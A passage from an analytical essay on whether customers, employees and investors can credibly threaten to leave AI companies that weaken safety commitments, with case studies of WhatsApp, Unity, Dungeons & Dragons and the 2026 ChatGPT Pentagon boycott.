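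The two kinds of comparison can also give conflicting results. Suppose OpenAI's models lied less often than Anthropic's in a test like this. A customer who wanted to leave Anthropic because of its 2026 rewrite might then choose OpenAI, but OpenAI's framework also has an exception for when rivals are careless. The customer would have to decide whether more honest models made up for that, and reasonable customers could disagree.

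Customers who can't tell which company is safer have little reason to switch, even if switching is free. Reducing switching costs therefore won't do much to make safety commitments credible unless somebody also makes the companies easier to compare. A useful comparison would list what each company currently promises on a few specific points, such as testing its models for biological weapons risks, and whether outsiders have confirmed that it keeps those promises.

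### Leaving for an open-weight model

Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own computers, or pay a hosting company to run it. The developer can't withdraw or alter a downloaded copy, so a customer who has one would not lose access as Fable's users did in June. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open models that were each available from at least ten hosts. They also found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, but accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025.

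Many customers evidently think closed models are worth the extra money. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a market in which customers who get relatively little value from AI move to cheap open models, while those who get the most value stay with premium ones. If that is right, the premium companies would lose a smaller share of their profit than of their customers.

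Customers don't always switch to a cheaper host, even when it offers the same model. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host would lose roughly 11% of its usage if it raised its price by 10%. The estimate is preliminary, and some of the shift in usage came from OpenRouter's software choosing hosts automatically.

Leaving for an open model can also defeat the purpose of leaving. A company that runs its own model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban customers who keep making them. Someone who runs an open model can skip these safeguards and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer can't recall the copies if it later discovers a serious danger. A bank that moves its customer-service software to an open model probably doesn't endanger anyone, and it takes revenue away from the company that weakened its promise. But if many customers do the same, they help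 fund a part of the industry where one company's safeguards are harder to enforce. A customer who objects to weaker safeguards might reasonably decide this is worse than staying.

### Who can make a believable threat

Businesses that already have a working second supplier can make the most believable threats to leave. They can move part of their work within days or weeks, and they pay enough for the company to notice. In the earlier invented example, backsliding became unprofitable if customers who accounted for 10% of profit left. Suppose that businesses with a tested second supplier bring in 40% of profit, and that each could move half its work during a 90-day notice period. Together they could remove 20% of profit, twice what is needed. But if only a quarter of them object to the change, the company loses 5% and can go ahead.

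A firm that relies on one AI provider and has built its software closely around one model can't credibly threaten to leave next month, but it can threaten to give its next project to a competitor, or to leave when its contract ends or the provider retires the model. The provider will take these threats more seriously if the firm has already started testing a competitor's model.

Paying consumers can leave faster than most businesses, but each brings in very little revenue, so many would have to leave to matter to the company. Those who already use another assistant are best placed to do so. A company has least to fear from people who use only its free version and have never tried a rival, even though they have no contract to break and perhaps nothing to move except a few old chats.

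## Cases in which users left or threatened to leave

Customers seldom have to carry out a threat to leave over a broken promise, and companies seldom publish figures when customers do leave, so most of the evidence comes from a few disputes that became news. Four of the best known involved the messaging app WhatsApp, the game engine Unity, the game Dungeons & Dragons and ChatGPT. In each case users objected to something the company had announced, some of them left, and the company made concessions. These disputes are famous because users revolted, so they can't show how often companies weaken promises without anyone objecting. But they help explain why some revolts achieve much more than others.

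### WhatsApp, 2021

When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum assured users that nothing would change for them. Two years later WhatsApp began sharing some account data, including phone numbers, with Facebook, and gave existing users thirty days to object to the use of that data for advertising. In early January 2021 it notified users in the app of a new privacy policy, which they had to accept by 8 February to keep using the app.

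WhatsApp notified users directly about five weeks ahead, but it explained the change badly. Many people thought Facebook would be able to read their private messages. WhatsApp replied that those messages would stay encrypted and that the update mainly concerned messages to businesses. So some people were leaving over a change that WhatsApp wasn't making. Its actual data sharing with Facebook had begun more than four years earlier.

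The alternatives to WhatsApp were free and took a minute to install. The app analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Signal, a rival app, was downloaded about 7.5 million times in five days. Telegram, another rival, reported 25 million new users in 72 hours. Together, these equal about 1.6% of the two billion users WhatsApp had at the time. The share who left was probably much smaller, because people could install a rival app and keep WhatsApp on the same phone.

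On 15 January, WhatsApp postponed the deadline for accepting the policy to 15 May. It later said that people who refused would gradually lose functions, then dropped that plan. WhatsApp kept the policy, but the users who objected had won more time and could ignore the pop-up asking them to accept without losing any functions.

Griggio, Nouwens and Klokmose (2022), in *Caught in the Network*, surveyed more than 1,500 WhatsApp users in Mexico, Spain, South Africa and the United Kingdom to learn what happened to those who wanted to leave. Many stayed because their contacts did. Some moved a few conversations to another app but kept WhatsApp for the rest, so they had more apps to check and Facebook kept most of its data. A person who wants to leave a messaging service has to persuade their family, their friends and perhaps their child's school to leave too, and five weeks' notice gives them little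 time to do it. By 2025 WhatsApp had more than three billion users.

Chatbot users mostly don't face this problem, but the WhatsApp case still shows that download figures can overstate how many people leave a service. Most people who downloaded Signal in its best week ever added it alongside WhatsApp.

### Unity, 2019 to 2024

Unity sells a game engine, the software developers use to build games. In December 2018 it changed its terms in a way that appeared to forbid some cloud services, and in January 2019 one of those services, Improbable, announced that games relying on it were in breach of Unity's terms. After an outcry, Unity reversed the change and promised that developers who stayed on their existing version of the engine could keep the terms that came with it, even if later terms were worse. It also promised to record changes to its terms in a public repository on GitHub, where people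 could compare versions.

As written, this was better protection than any of the AI companies' standard terms offer, because it promised developers both a redline of any changes and a right to keep the old terms. But Unity hadn't protected either promise from later changes. It later took the repository offline, and in April 2023 it removed the clause about old versions from its terms, but few developers noticed.

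On 12 September 2023, Unity announced a fee of up to 20 cents each time somebody installed a game that had passed certain levels of revenue and installations. The fee would start on 1 January 2024 and would apply to new installations of games already on sale. The announcement led developers to check archived copies of Unity's terms, where they found a clause that had since been removed. Unity said it had taken down the repository that recorded changes to the terms because so few people looked at it. That may well be true, but low traffic is a poor reason to take down a record of changes, because hardly anybody reads one until they need it.

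Unity had given 111 days' notice of the fee, which would be generous for a consumer service. But a game can take several years to build, and a studio about to release one couldn't rebuild it on another engine by January. It could, however, threaten to build its next game on another engine. Mega Crit, which made the card game *Slay the Spire*, said it would move its unfinished new game to a different engine unless Unity completely reversed the change, even though it would lose work by doing so. It later moved to Godot, a free, open-source engine.

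A group of mobile studios found a quicker way to put pressure on Unity. They kept their games on its engine but switched off its advertising service, which places adverts in games and brought in more revenue than the engine did. A studio can switch the service off or back on within a day. Similarly, a business can keep its existing software on one AI model while sending part of its daily work to a rival.

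Unity retreated within ten days. It exempted the free version of the engine, limited the fee to games built on versions released in 2024 or later, and let developers pay 2.5% of revenue instead if that was less. It also restored the public repository and the promise about old terms. Its chief executive left in October. In September 2024, under a new chief executive, Unity abolished the fee for games and raised subscription prices instead, by 8% for one paid plan and 25% for another.

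Nobody knows how many developers left Unity for good, but the GMTK Game Jam, a large yearly contest to build a small game in a few days, gives some indication. Unity's share of the entries fell from 59% in July 2023 to 43% in August 2024, while Godot's rose from 19% to 37%. Contestants start from nothing, so they can change engines much more easily than a studio halfway through a project, and many are hobbyists who pay Unity nothing. The fall therefore probably overstates the revenue that Unity lost at the time, although some of those hobbyists will be running paying studios five years later.

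Developers objected mainly to the new fee. If Unity had only deleted the clause about old versions, it would probably have avoided a backlash, since it had already done so for the five months before it announced the fee.

### Dungeons & Dragons, 2023

Wizards of the Coast, a Hasbro subsidiary, publishes the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. In 2000 it began letting other publishers use the game's core rules for free under the Open Game License. The licence's text included the word "perpetual" but not "irrevocable". For years Wizards also told publishers that they could keep using an old version of the licence if they disliked a new one. Small companies built their whole business on this assurance.

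In December 2022 Wizards said it was preparing a new licence under which the largest publishers would pay royalties, but it did not say it intended to end the old one. That intention became public on 5 January 2023, when Linda Codega of Gizmodo reported on a leaked draft. Under the draft, the old licence was no longer authorised, and publishers would owe up to 25% of their annual revenue above $750,000. The new terms were to take effect on 13 January, so publishers who learned of them from the leak had about a week's notice.

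The publishers couldn't quickly rewrite hundreds of books, but players could put pressure on Wizards for them. Many players subscribed to D&D Beyond, Wizards' online service, for a few dollars a month, and campaigners urged them to cancel. Cancelling was easy, and players kept the digital books they had bought and could resubscribe at any time. Wizards never published the number of cancellations, but Codega, citing unnamed people inside the company, reported that executives were watching them closely. Paizo, a rival publisher, announced that it was working on a new open licence that no single company would control. It also said it had sold in two weeks what it had expected to be an eight-month supply of its main rulebook.

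Wizards gave way in stages. On 13 January it dropped the royalties. On 19 January it published a milder draft that would still have ended the old licence, and asked for comments. More than 15,000 people responded. Of these, 88% said they would not want to publish under the new licence, and 89% were dissatisfied with the plan to end the old one. On 27 January, 22 days after the leak, Wizards left the old licence in place and released the core rules under a Creative Commons licence that it cannot revoke.

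Voice and exit worked together in this case. Cancellations gave the players' complaints more weight, and Wizards learned from the survey exactly what would satisfy them. If players had resubscribed after Wizards made its first concession on 13 January, they would not have won the one that mattered most to publishers.

Of the four companies, only Wizards gave up the power to change its new promise. It could do so because the promise was a permission, which a company can grant permanently. An AI company that promises to test its future models has to do the testing each time, so it can't fulfill the promise with a single grant, although it could give someone else the right to enforce it.

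### ChatGPT, 2026

Of the four cases, the dispute over ChatGPT is the closest to an AI safety commitment, and its figures have been misread the most often. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hours later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the department. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the value of the deal at up to $200 million.

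OpenAI had not clearly broken a written promise. It had already removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and it said the new agreement contained much the same limits Anthropic had asked for. Many users were angry because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's position and then signed a deal that Anthropic had turned down. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, people urging others to leave also mentioned an older grievance, a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Trump.

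Users had no advance notice, since OpenAI announced the agreement only after reaching it. But they could leave immediately. Claude had a free version and had recently added a feature for importing memories from another assistant.

On Saturday 28 February, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reports that it passed ChatGPT in total US downloads for the first time the following Monday. The dispute was only part of the cause, because Claude had been climbing since Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI for putting adverts in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Claude rose from 42nd place into the top ten after those advertisements and stayed there. But Sensor Tower's own figures put it more than twenty places below the top on 22 February,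 which would mean the Pentagon dispute had a larger effect.

### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

The most quoted figure comes from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), a Sensor Tower analysis that estimates US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% between Friday and Saturday. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* (Ekpotu, 2026) concluded that OpenAI had lost "millions of its loyal customers in a single weekend" because of the deal, but the 295% figure can't support that conclusion.

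A rise of 295% means that about four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday. Converting this to a share of users requires knowing how many people delete the app on a normal day, which Sensor Tower did not publish. Lee adds that daily uninstalls averaged three times their usual level from Saturday to Tuesday. The table applies both figures to three hypothetical levels of normal daily uninstalls.

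| Share of users who delete the app on a normal day (invented) | Share who deleted it on 28 February | Extra deletions over the four days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.4% of users |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% of users |
| 0.5% | 2% | 4% of users |

The same headline could therefore mean that one user in 250 deleted the app, or one in 25. Even if we knew the correct share, we would not know how many customers left. Deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, and people can keep using ChatGPT in a browser or reinstall the app later. Many of those who deleted it may never have paid.

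Lee's figures for actual use suggest a fairly small loss. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but was only 2% lower than in the previous week. Visits to the ChatGPT website fell further, by 17%. Both comparisons are rough, because Lee's reference date is a Monday and people may use ChatGPT differently at weekends. Worldwide, use of the app rose by 3% on the Monday after the deal. Use of Claude's app rose by 10% that day, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about sixty times as large.

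*'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported on 2 March that the boycott campaign, QuitGPT, claimed more than 1.5 million people had taken action. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gives a later claim of 2.5 million. Both totals combine people who cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app or shared a message about the boycott, so they can include people who kept using ChatGPT. The campaign also had an interest in reporting a large total, since people are more willing to join a boycott that seems to be working.

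### Whether the users stayed away

OpenAI's later figures show no obvious sign of lasting damage from the boycott. In February 2026 the company said that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million individual subscribers. By early December it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, including over 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. The December count of paying users may include people whose employers pay, whereas OpenAI reported nine million business users separately in February. Even with those added to the February figure, the number of paying users grew by about 70% in ten months.

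Growth was slower in the months just after the boycott. Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026) reported at the end of July that ChatGPT was only then approaching a billion weekly users, which OpenAI had hoped to reach by the end of 2025. ChatGPT then added 200 million users in two months during the autumn, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with an OpenAI product manager. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Has a Loyalty Problem and Gemini Knows It* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of AI users worldwide at 46.4% in May, down from more than half earlier in the year. AdNews' *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (2026), an opinion column from July, mentions a drop in paid subscriptions but gives no figure.

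The boycott may have contributed to this slow period. But OpenAI had missed its target before the boycott began, and Google's Gemini was competing hard for the same users. Separating these causes would require a comparison group, such as a country where nobody heard about the Pentagon deal.

Ordinary turnover makes the effect even harder to detect. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used credit and debit card records to follow American consumers who paid for AI services. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's paying consumers were still paying it a year later. If the same proportion leaves every month, a provider loses between 6% and 13% of them each month. Outsiders and the company's own board would both find it hard to notice a boycott that removed an extra 1%.

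Egan and colleagues also found that switching rises around major model releases. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that payments to Anthropic grew rapidly after one such release. Consumers evidently do leave in large numbers, but mostly for a better product. In April 2026, two months after the boycott began, 2.4% of American consumers in the data were paying OpenAI and 0.5% were paying Anthropic.

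This turnover also gives users some power, because a company that has to win back a large part of its customers each year depends on its reputation with people who have not yet decided. According to Egan and colleagues, consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026, compared with about 20% of Anthropic's, so OpenAI had more reason than Anthropic to worry about a consumer boycott.

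### What OpenAI changed

On Monday 2 March, three days after it announced the agreement, OpenAI published additional contract language. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left open how much constrained monitoring was acceptable. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the new wording, which bans intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The ban also covers personal data bought from commercial sellers, a common way for agencies to get information without a warrant. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Altman admitted that the company had rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

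This was a real but limited concession. The ban covers only intentional surveillance, and users have no contract with the Pentagon that would let them enforce it. RANE (2026), a political risk firm, pointed out that Altman announced no change on lethal autonomous weapons, the other main point of dispute. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cites a report that the two sides had not formally signed the revised agreement as of 3 March. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled messages that week had only raised more doubts about what it would be willing to do for the government.

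A rough calculation suggests why OpenAI might have reacted so quickly. If its 50 million subscribers paid $20 a month on average, they brought in $12 billion a year. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 1.7% of that. OpenAI would have lost as much revenue as the contract could bring in if about 830,000 subscribers had cancelled for a year. That is a little over half of the 1.5 million people QuitGPT claimed on the day of the amendment, and OpenAI couldn't yet know how many of its cancellations would last.

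The calculation leaves out a good deal, including the value to OpenAI of friendly relations with the government. Rewording a clause was also a much smaller concession than giving up the contract, so even a small risk of losing subscribers could justify it. Users weren't the only source of pressure. Altman called a meeting of all employees for the day after the amendment, and press criticism was severe. The timing fits the view that users influenced OpenAI by threatening to leave, but it would also fit if the company was mainly worried about its own staff.

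### Four days after the pause promise

Anthropic gained these users four days after it dropped its promise to pause. Claude rose to the top of the App Store partly because people saw Anthropic as the company that kept to its principles.

The coincidence is weak evidence that users don't care about safety commitments. Most of the people who downloaded Claude that weekend had probably never heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Some of those who had may have disliked the rewrite but still preferred Anthropic to a company they trusted less. And because the two events were so close together, the gain in new users would have hidden any loss of customers over the rewrite.

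The week does show that a company can weaken its main safety commitment without visible commercial harm, even when millions of people are thinking about AI companies' ethics. Unlike the rewrite, the Pentagon dispute had a named opponent, a deadline and a rival that did the opposite within hours, and anyone could understand a sentence such as "they refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance". The rewrite was a long document about what Anthropic would do in circumstances that had not yet arisen, and nobody could point to a competitor that had kept a stronger promise to pause.

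The episode can also be seen as encouraging, because Anthropic gave up a government contract rather than drop a limit, and consumers rewarded it. Most of the theory about exit concerns customers who punish a company for breaking a promise, but many of those who acted here were new customers rewarding a company for keeping one. That may be easier to bring about, since people can download a second app without giving up anything.

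### What the successful revolts had in common

| | WhatsApp, 2021 | Unity, 2023 | Dungeons & Dragons, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users had been told | Nothing would change under Facebook | Developers could keep the terms of their version | Publishers could keep using the old licence | No clear promise; Altman had backed Anthropic's limits |
| Notice | About five weeks, in the app | 111 days for the fee; little or none for the deleted clause | About a week, through a leak | None |
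| Where users could go | Signal, Telegram | Unreal, Godot | Paizo and other publishers' games | Claude, Gemini |
| How many left | Unknown; rivals' sign-ups equalled about 1.6% of users | Unknown; share of one contest's entries fell from 59% to 43% | Unknown; Wizards published no figure | Unknown; US daily use of the app about 2% lower in a week |
| For how long | Most kept or resumed using it | Some for good | Unknown | Paying users had grown by about 70% or more by December |
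| What the company changed | Postponed the deadline; kept the policy | Cut back the fee in ten days, abolished it in a year | Withdrew the plan in 22 days; released the rules irrevocably | Added limits on surveillance in three days; kept the contract |

No one outside the companies knows how many customers left in any of the four cases. The companies responded within days, long before they could have known how many would stay away, so they were reacting to a forecast. A few days of alarming departures can therefore be enough to make a company respond if it can't tell whether they will continue.

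Unity and Wizards conceded the most, and in both cases users revolted before the change took effect. Neither company had yet earned anything from the new fee or royalties, so backing down meant giving up only revenue they hoped for. WhatsApp had been sharing data with Facebook for years and would have had to dismantle a working system to back down. Wizards' users learned of the change from a leak, so users can revolt before a change takes effect even without notice from the company, but someone has to warn them.

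The people who objected to Unity's fee and Wizards' licence could also work out what the change would cost them or a publisher they liked. A Unity developer, for example, could multiply installations by 20 cents. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 campaigns against AI systems and likewise found that outcomes depend partly on how tangible the harm is and whether people can attribute it to someone. Other recurring factors were coalitions and publicity, what the institution would lose by conceding, and whether a workable alternative to the system existed. The paper uses well-documented cases, so its sample has the same bias towards campaigns that attracted attention.

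An alternative helped only if people could move to it one at a time. Signal was as good as WhatsApp in most respects, but it was of little use to someone whose friends stayed on WhatsApp. Developers, players and chatbot users could leave without waiting for anyone else. Those who couldn't move their existing work could still withdraw something smaller straight away, such as adverts in a mobile game or a subscription of a few dollars a month.

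The most successful campaigners didn't accept the first offer. Pi and colleagues list strategic concessions and delay among the ways institutions resist accountability, and they advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after an initial victory. Dungeons & Dragons players kept objecting after Wizards dropped the royalties, and they got the old licence back two weeks later. By contrast, WhatsApp postponed its deadline by three months, and by May most people had stopped paying attention.

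## People at risk who are not customers, and who can act for them

The developers who objected to Unity's fee on each installation would have had to pay it. But when an AI company weakens a safeguard against catastrophe, most of the people it endangers are not its customers, so they have no subscription to cancel. They depend on customers, employees, investors or governments to object for them, and each group has its own interests.

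### How little of the harm falls on customers

Suppose an AI company with 50 million paying customers loosens its privacy policy, causing $100 million of harm a year. Nearly all the harm falls on the customers, about $2 each. Those who mind can leave, and the company then stops collecting new data about them.

Now suppose the company instead stops testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and that this adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is the same:

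$1 trillion × 1/10,000 = $100 million a year.

Spread evenly over 8 billion people, a $100 million loss is 1.25 cents each. The 50 million customers together bear $625,000 of it, or about 0.6%. In the earlier invented example, a company gained $10 million a year by dropping a safety commitment. Here the world would lose ten times that amount, but no customer would lose enough to justify spending five minutes cancelling.

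The harm wouldn't spread evenly, but even if customers bore five times the average, each would lose about 6 cents a year, and everyone else would still bear 97% of the harm. People may also dread a deadly epidemic more than these averages suggest, but that doesn't give customers a selfish reason to leave, because leaving wouldn't make them any less exposed to the attack.

### Customers who act on principle or fear liability

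Customers sometimes act for strangers, and they don't need to be unusually selfless to do so. Suppose a customer gives harm to strangers one-hundredth of the weight they give harm to themselves. They would count the $100 million in harm as $1 million, far more than a chatbot subscription is worth to them. But leaving prevents the harm only if it changes the company's decision. If the chance of that is 1 in 10 million, leaving is worth 10 cents to them.

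Many people who leave a company on principle just don't want to give it their money, whether or not leaving changes anything. The boycott that followed the Pentagon dispute suggests there are many such people when the issue is easy to understand. A large business customer is more likely to affect the company's decision, but its managers usually have to convince owners who want a profit that leaving is worth the cost.

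Managers at a business that uses AI can more easily justify acting for people at risk if they fear a lawsuit. A bank whose AI agent leaks customers' records may have to compensate them, so its lawyers have reason to object if the supplier stops testing for such leaks. If a stranger used the same model to make a weapon, a victim would find it much harder to hold the bank liable. Fear of liability therefore gives businesses more reason to guard against accidents in their own use of AI than against the catastrophes that safety frameworks mainly address.

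For the largest disasters, liability may not fully deter even the AI company, because it can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

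### Customers who want a faster product

Some customers would welcome weaker safeguards, as the complaints about Fable's stricter ones suggest. Suppose a company announces that its model will refuse fewer questions about biology. If the announcement drives away customers who account for 2% of its profit but attracts new ones who bring in 3%, the company gains from the reaction as well as from the change.

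A lawsuit from September 2026 shows how customers' interests can conflict with restraint. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, expressed support the same day. Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argued that the leaders had made an illegal agreement and that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

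Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers accepted each company's right to slow down on its own and did not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They objected to competitors slowing down together. Their lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

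The plaintiffs' legal claim depends on treating a slowdown as a loss to subscribers, who pay partly for the improvements they expect. Four plaintiffs can't show what most subscribers want, and many members of the proposed class might gladly accept slower progress. As evidence of an agreement to slow down, the plaintiffs cited a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". So a company risks losing customers if it slows down alone, and risks being sued by them if it arranges a slowdown with its rivals.

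The companies disagreed about how serious the legal obstacle was. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while OpenAI's Altman said the work did not need to wait for one.

### When leaving helps a less careful rival

Customers who leave in protest may take their money to a company that is more dangerous. To see how this could backfire, suppose the risk from each company's models is proportional to its share of the business. The careful company's risk is 1.0 if it has the whole market, rising to 1.2 after it weakens a safeguard. Its careless rival's would be 2.0. If a tenth of the business moves to the rival, the total becomes

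(0.9 × 1.2) + (0.1 × 2.0) = 1.28.

The protest has made the public slightly less safe. In reality, as with a move to open-weight models, most of the added danger would probably come from helping to pay for the rival's next model.

The usual reply is that a threat to leave can work without being carried out. If the careful company believes its customers will leave, it keeps the safeguard, the risk stays at 1.0 and nobody moves. However, the company may doubt that people who care about safety would pay a less careful competitor. Customers can make the threat more believable by choosing an alternative that is at least as careful, if there is one, or by reducing their use of AI.

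Punishing broken promises could also discourage companies from making them. A company that never promised to pause can't lose customers by dropping the promise. If customers leave a company whose safeguards fall from excellent to good but ignore one whose safeguards were always poor, companies are safest promising very little. Customers can avoid this by comparing what companies do now as well as how their promises have changed, though such comparisons are hard.

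Companies also argue that they would lose influence if they lost revenue, much as Anthropic argued that it would lose influence if it paused alone. Anthropic makes a similar argument to investors in its prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company as planning to use AI to improve its own AI and claiming that it would lose to rivals if it did not succeed.

This argument has some merit, since a bankrupt developer sets no example. But the company could use the argument to excuse any weakening of its commitments that makes money, and its influence only helps the public if it uses that influence to do something its rivals would not. The argument is also weaker for a rich company. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, before it listed its shares. If it lost customers who provided 5% of its revenue, it would still be one of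 the most influential companies in the industry.

### Employees

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much pressure employees can exert. The board fired Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Investors also pressed for his return. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

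OpenAI's employees had almost everything that makes a threat to leave believable. They had somewhere to go, they could go together, and the company could not quickly replace them. But they used this leverage against the board of a nonprofit whose purpose was to put humanity's interests ahead of profit. They also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. An independent review later found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety. The episode shows that employees can overrule a board within days, but not that they would do so to protect strangers.

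Employees have sometimes acted for strangers. Pi and colleagues found that professional and employee groups often contest uses of AI that haven't harmed them, and cite the protests that stopped Google's work on Project Maven, a military contract to analyse drone footage. Google published its AI Principles in 2018, soon after those protests. In 2025, it removed the list of applications it would not pursue, and no comparable protest followed. Employees who protest can also lose their jobs. In 2024, Google fired about 50 people over protests against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government.

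OpenAI had also made it expensive for employees to leave and then speak freely. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, expecting to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce most of these agreements.

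The agreements would also have weakened customers' threat to leave. An employee may know that the company has stopped doing a safety test long before outsiders can detect it through an archive or watchdog. If employees must promise to keep quiet when they leave, outsiders learn that they resigned but not why. California's SB 53 now bars companies from retaliating when employees responsible for managing severe risks report certain dangers to the state's attorney general.

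Unvested shares can still tie employees to a company. Suppose an engineer will receive $1 million in shares a year for the next three years if she stays. Leaving today would cost her up to $3 million, less whatever a new employer offers to replace it. With 90 days' notice of a change she opposes, she could collect about $250,000 more and look for a job before resigning. Going public may have made leaving easier for some of Anthropic's staff. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and having that cash would make it easier to afford giving up the rest.

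The best legal argument for giving employees notice comes from Arnow-Richman's *Modifying At-Will Employment Contracts* (2016). Most American workers are employed at will, meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time. When an employer imposes worse terms, many courts treat continued employment as enough in return for the workers' agreement. Others require a separate benefit, such as a bonus. Arnow-Richman argues that neither approach gives workers a real choice, because refusing the new terms often means losing their job that day. She would have courts enforce a change only if the employer had given workers enough notice to understand it and look for other work, because the threat to leave is often their only bargaining power.

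How long that takes depends on the job. Arnow-Richman cites a California case in which the employer gave six months' notice before ending a job security policy. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so employees who had joined because of the promise to pause had no time to look for another job before the promise lapsed. Some of them probably knew a rewrite was coming, since colleagues had worked on it for a year. Arnow-Richman's rule would not have helped the others, because it covers terms of employment, such as pay and non-compete clauses, and a safety framework usually isn't one. A company could voluntarily give the same notice before changing its framework.

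### Investors

Anyone who owns shares in a listed company can sell them within seconds. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But selling shares puts less direct pressure on a company than cancelling a subscription, because a sale between investors takes no money from the company, even if the share price falls.

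A lower share price still matters to a company that pays its staff in shares or needs to raise money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, several times its cash, and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience. But investors who sell on principle rarely move the price for long, because others buy the shares once they look cheap. The finance researchers Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that such selling has had almost no effect on what companies pay to raise money.

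Most shareholders also have a financial reason to prefer weaker commitments if these raise profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against those of the public. Shareholders don't always oppose restraint, though. For example, Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its November pause.

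Investors who own shares across the whole market have more reason to worry about harm to third parties. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that Anthropic's shares may soon reach the index funds in many Americans' retirement accounts. Suppose such a fund owns 1% of every listed company, and weakening a safeguard adds $10 billion to the AI company's value but exposes the other companies to $20 billion of expected losses. The fund gains $100 million on its shares in the AI company but has an expected loss of $200 million on its other shares. It therefore has a financial reason to object, but it can't sell in protest because it has to hold whatever is in the index.

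The fund could vote against the managers, but at Anthropic its vote would have little effect. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a company they own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report, says that ordinary shareholders may have little practical influence.

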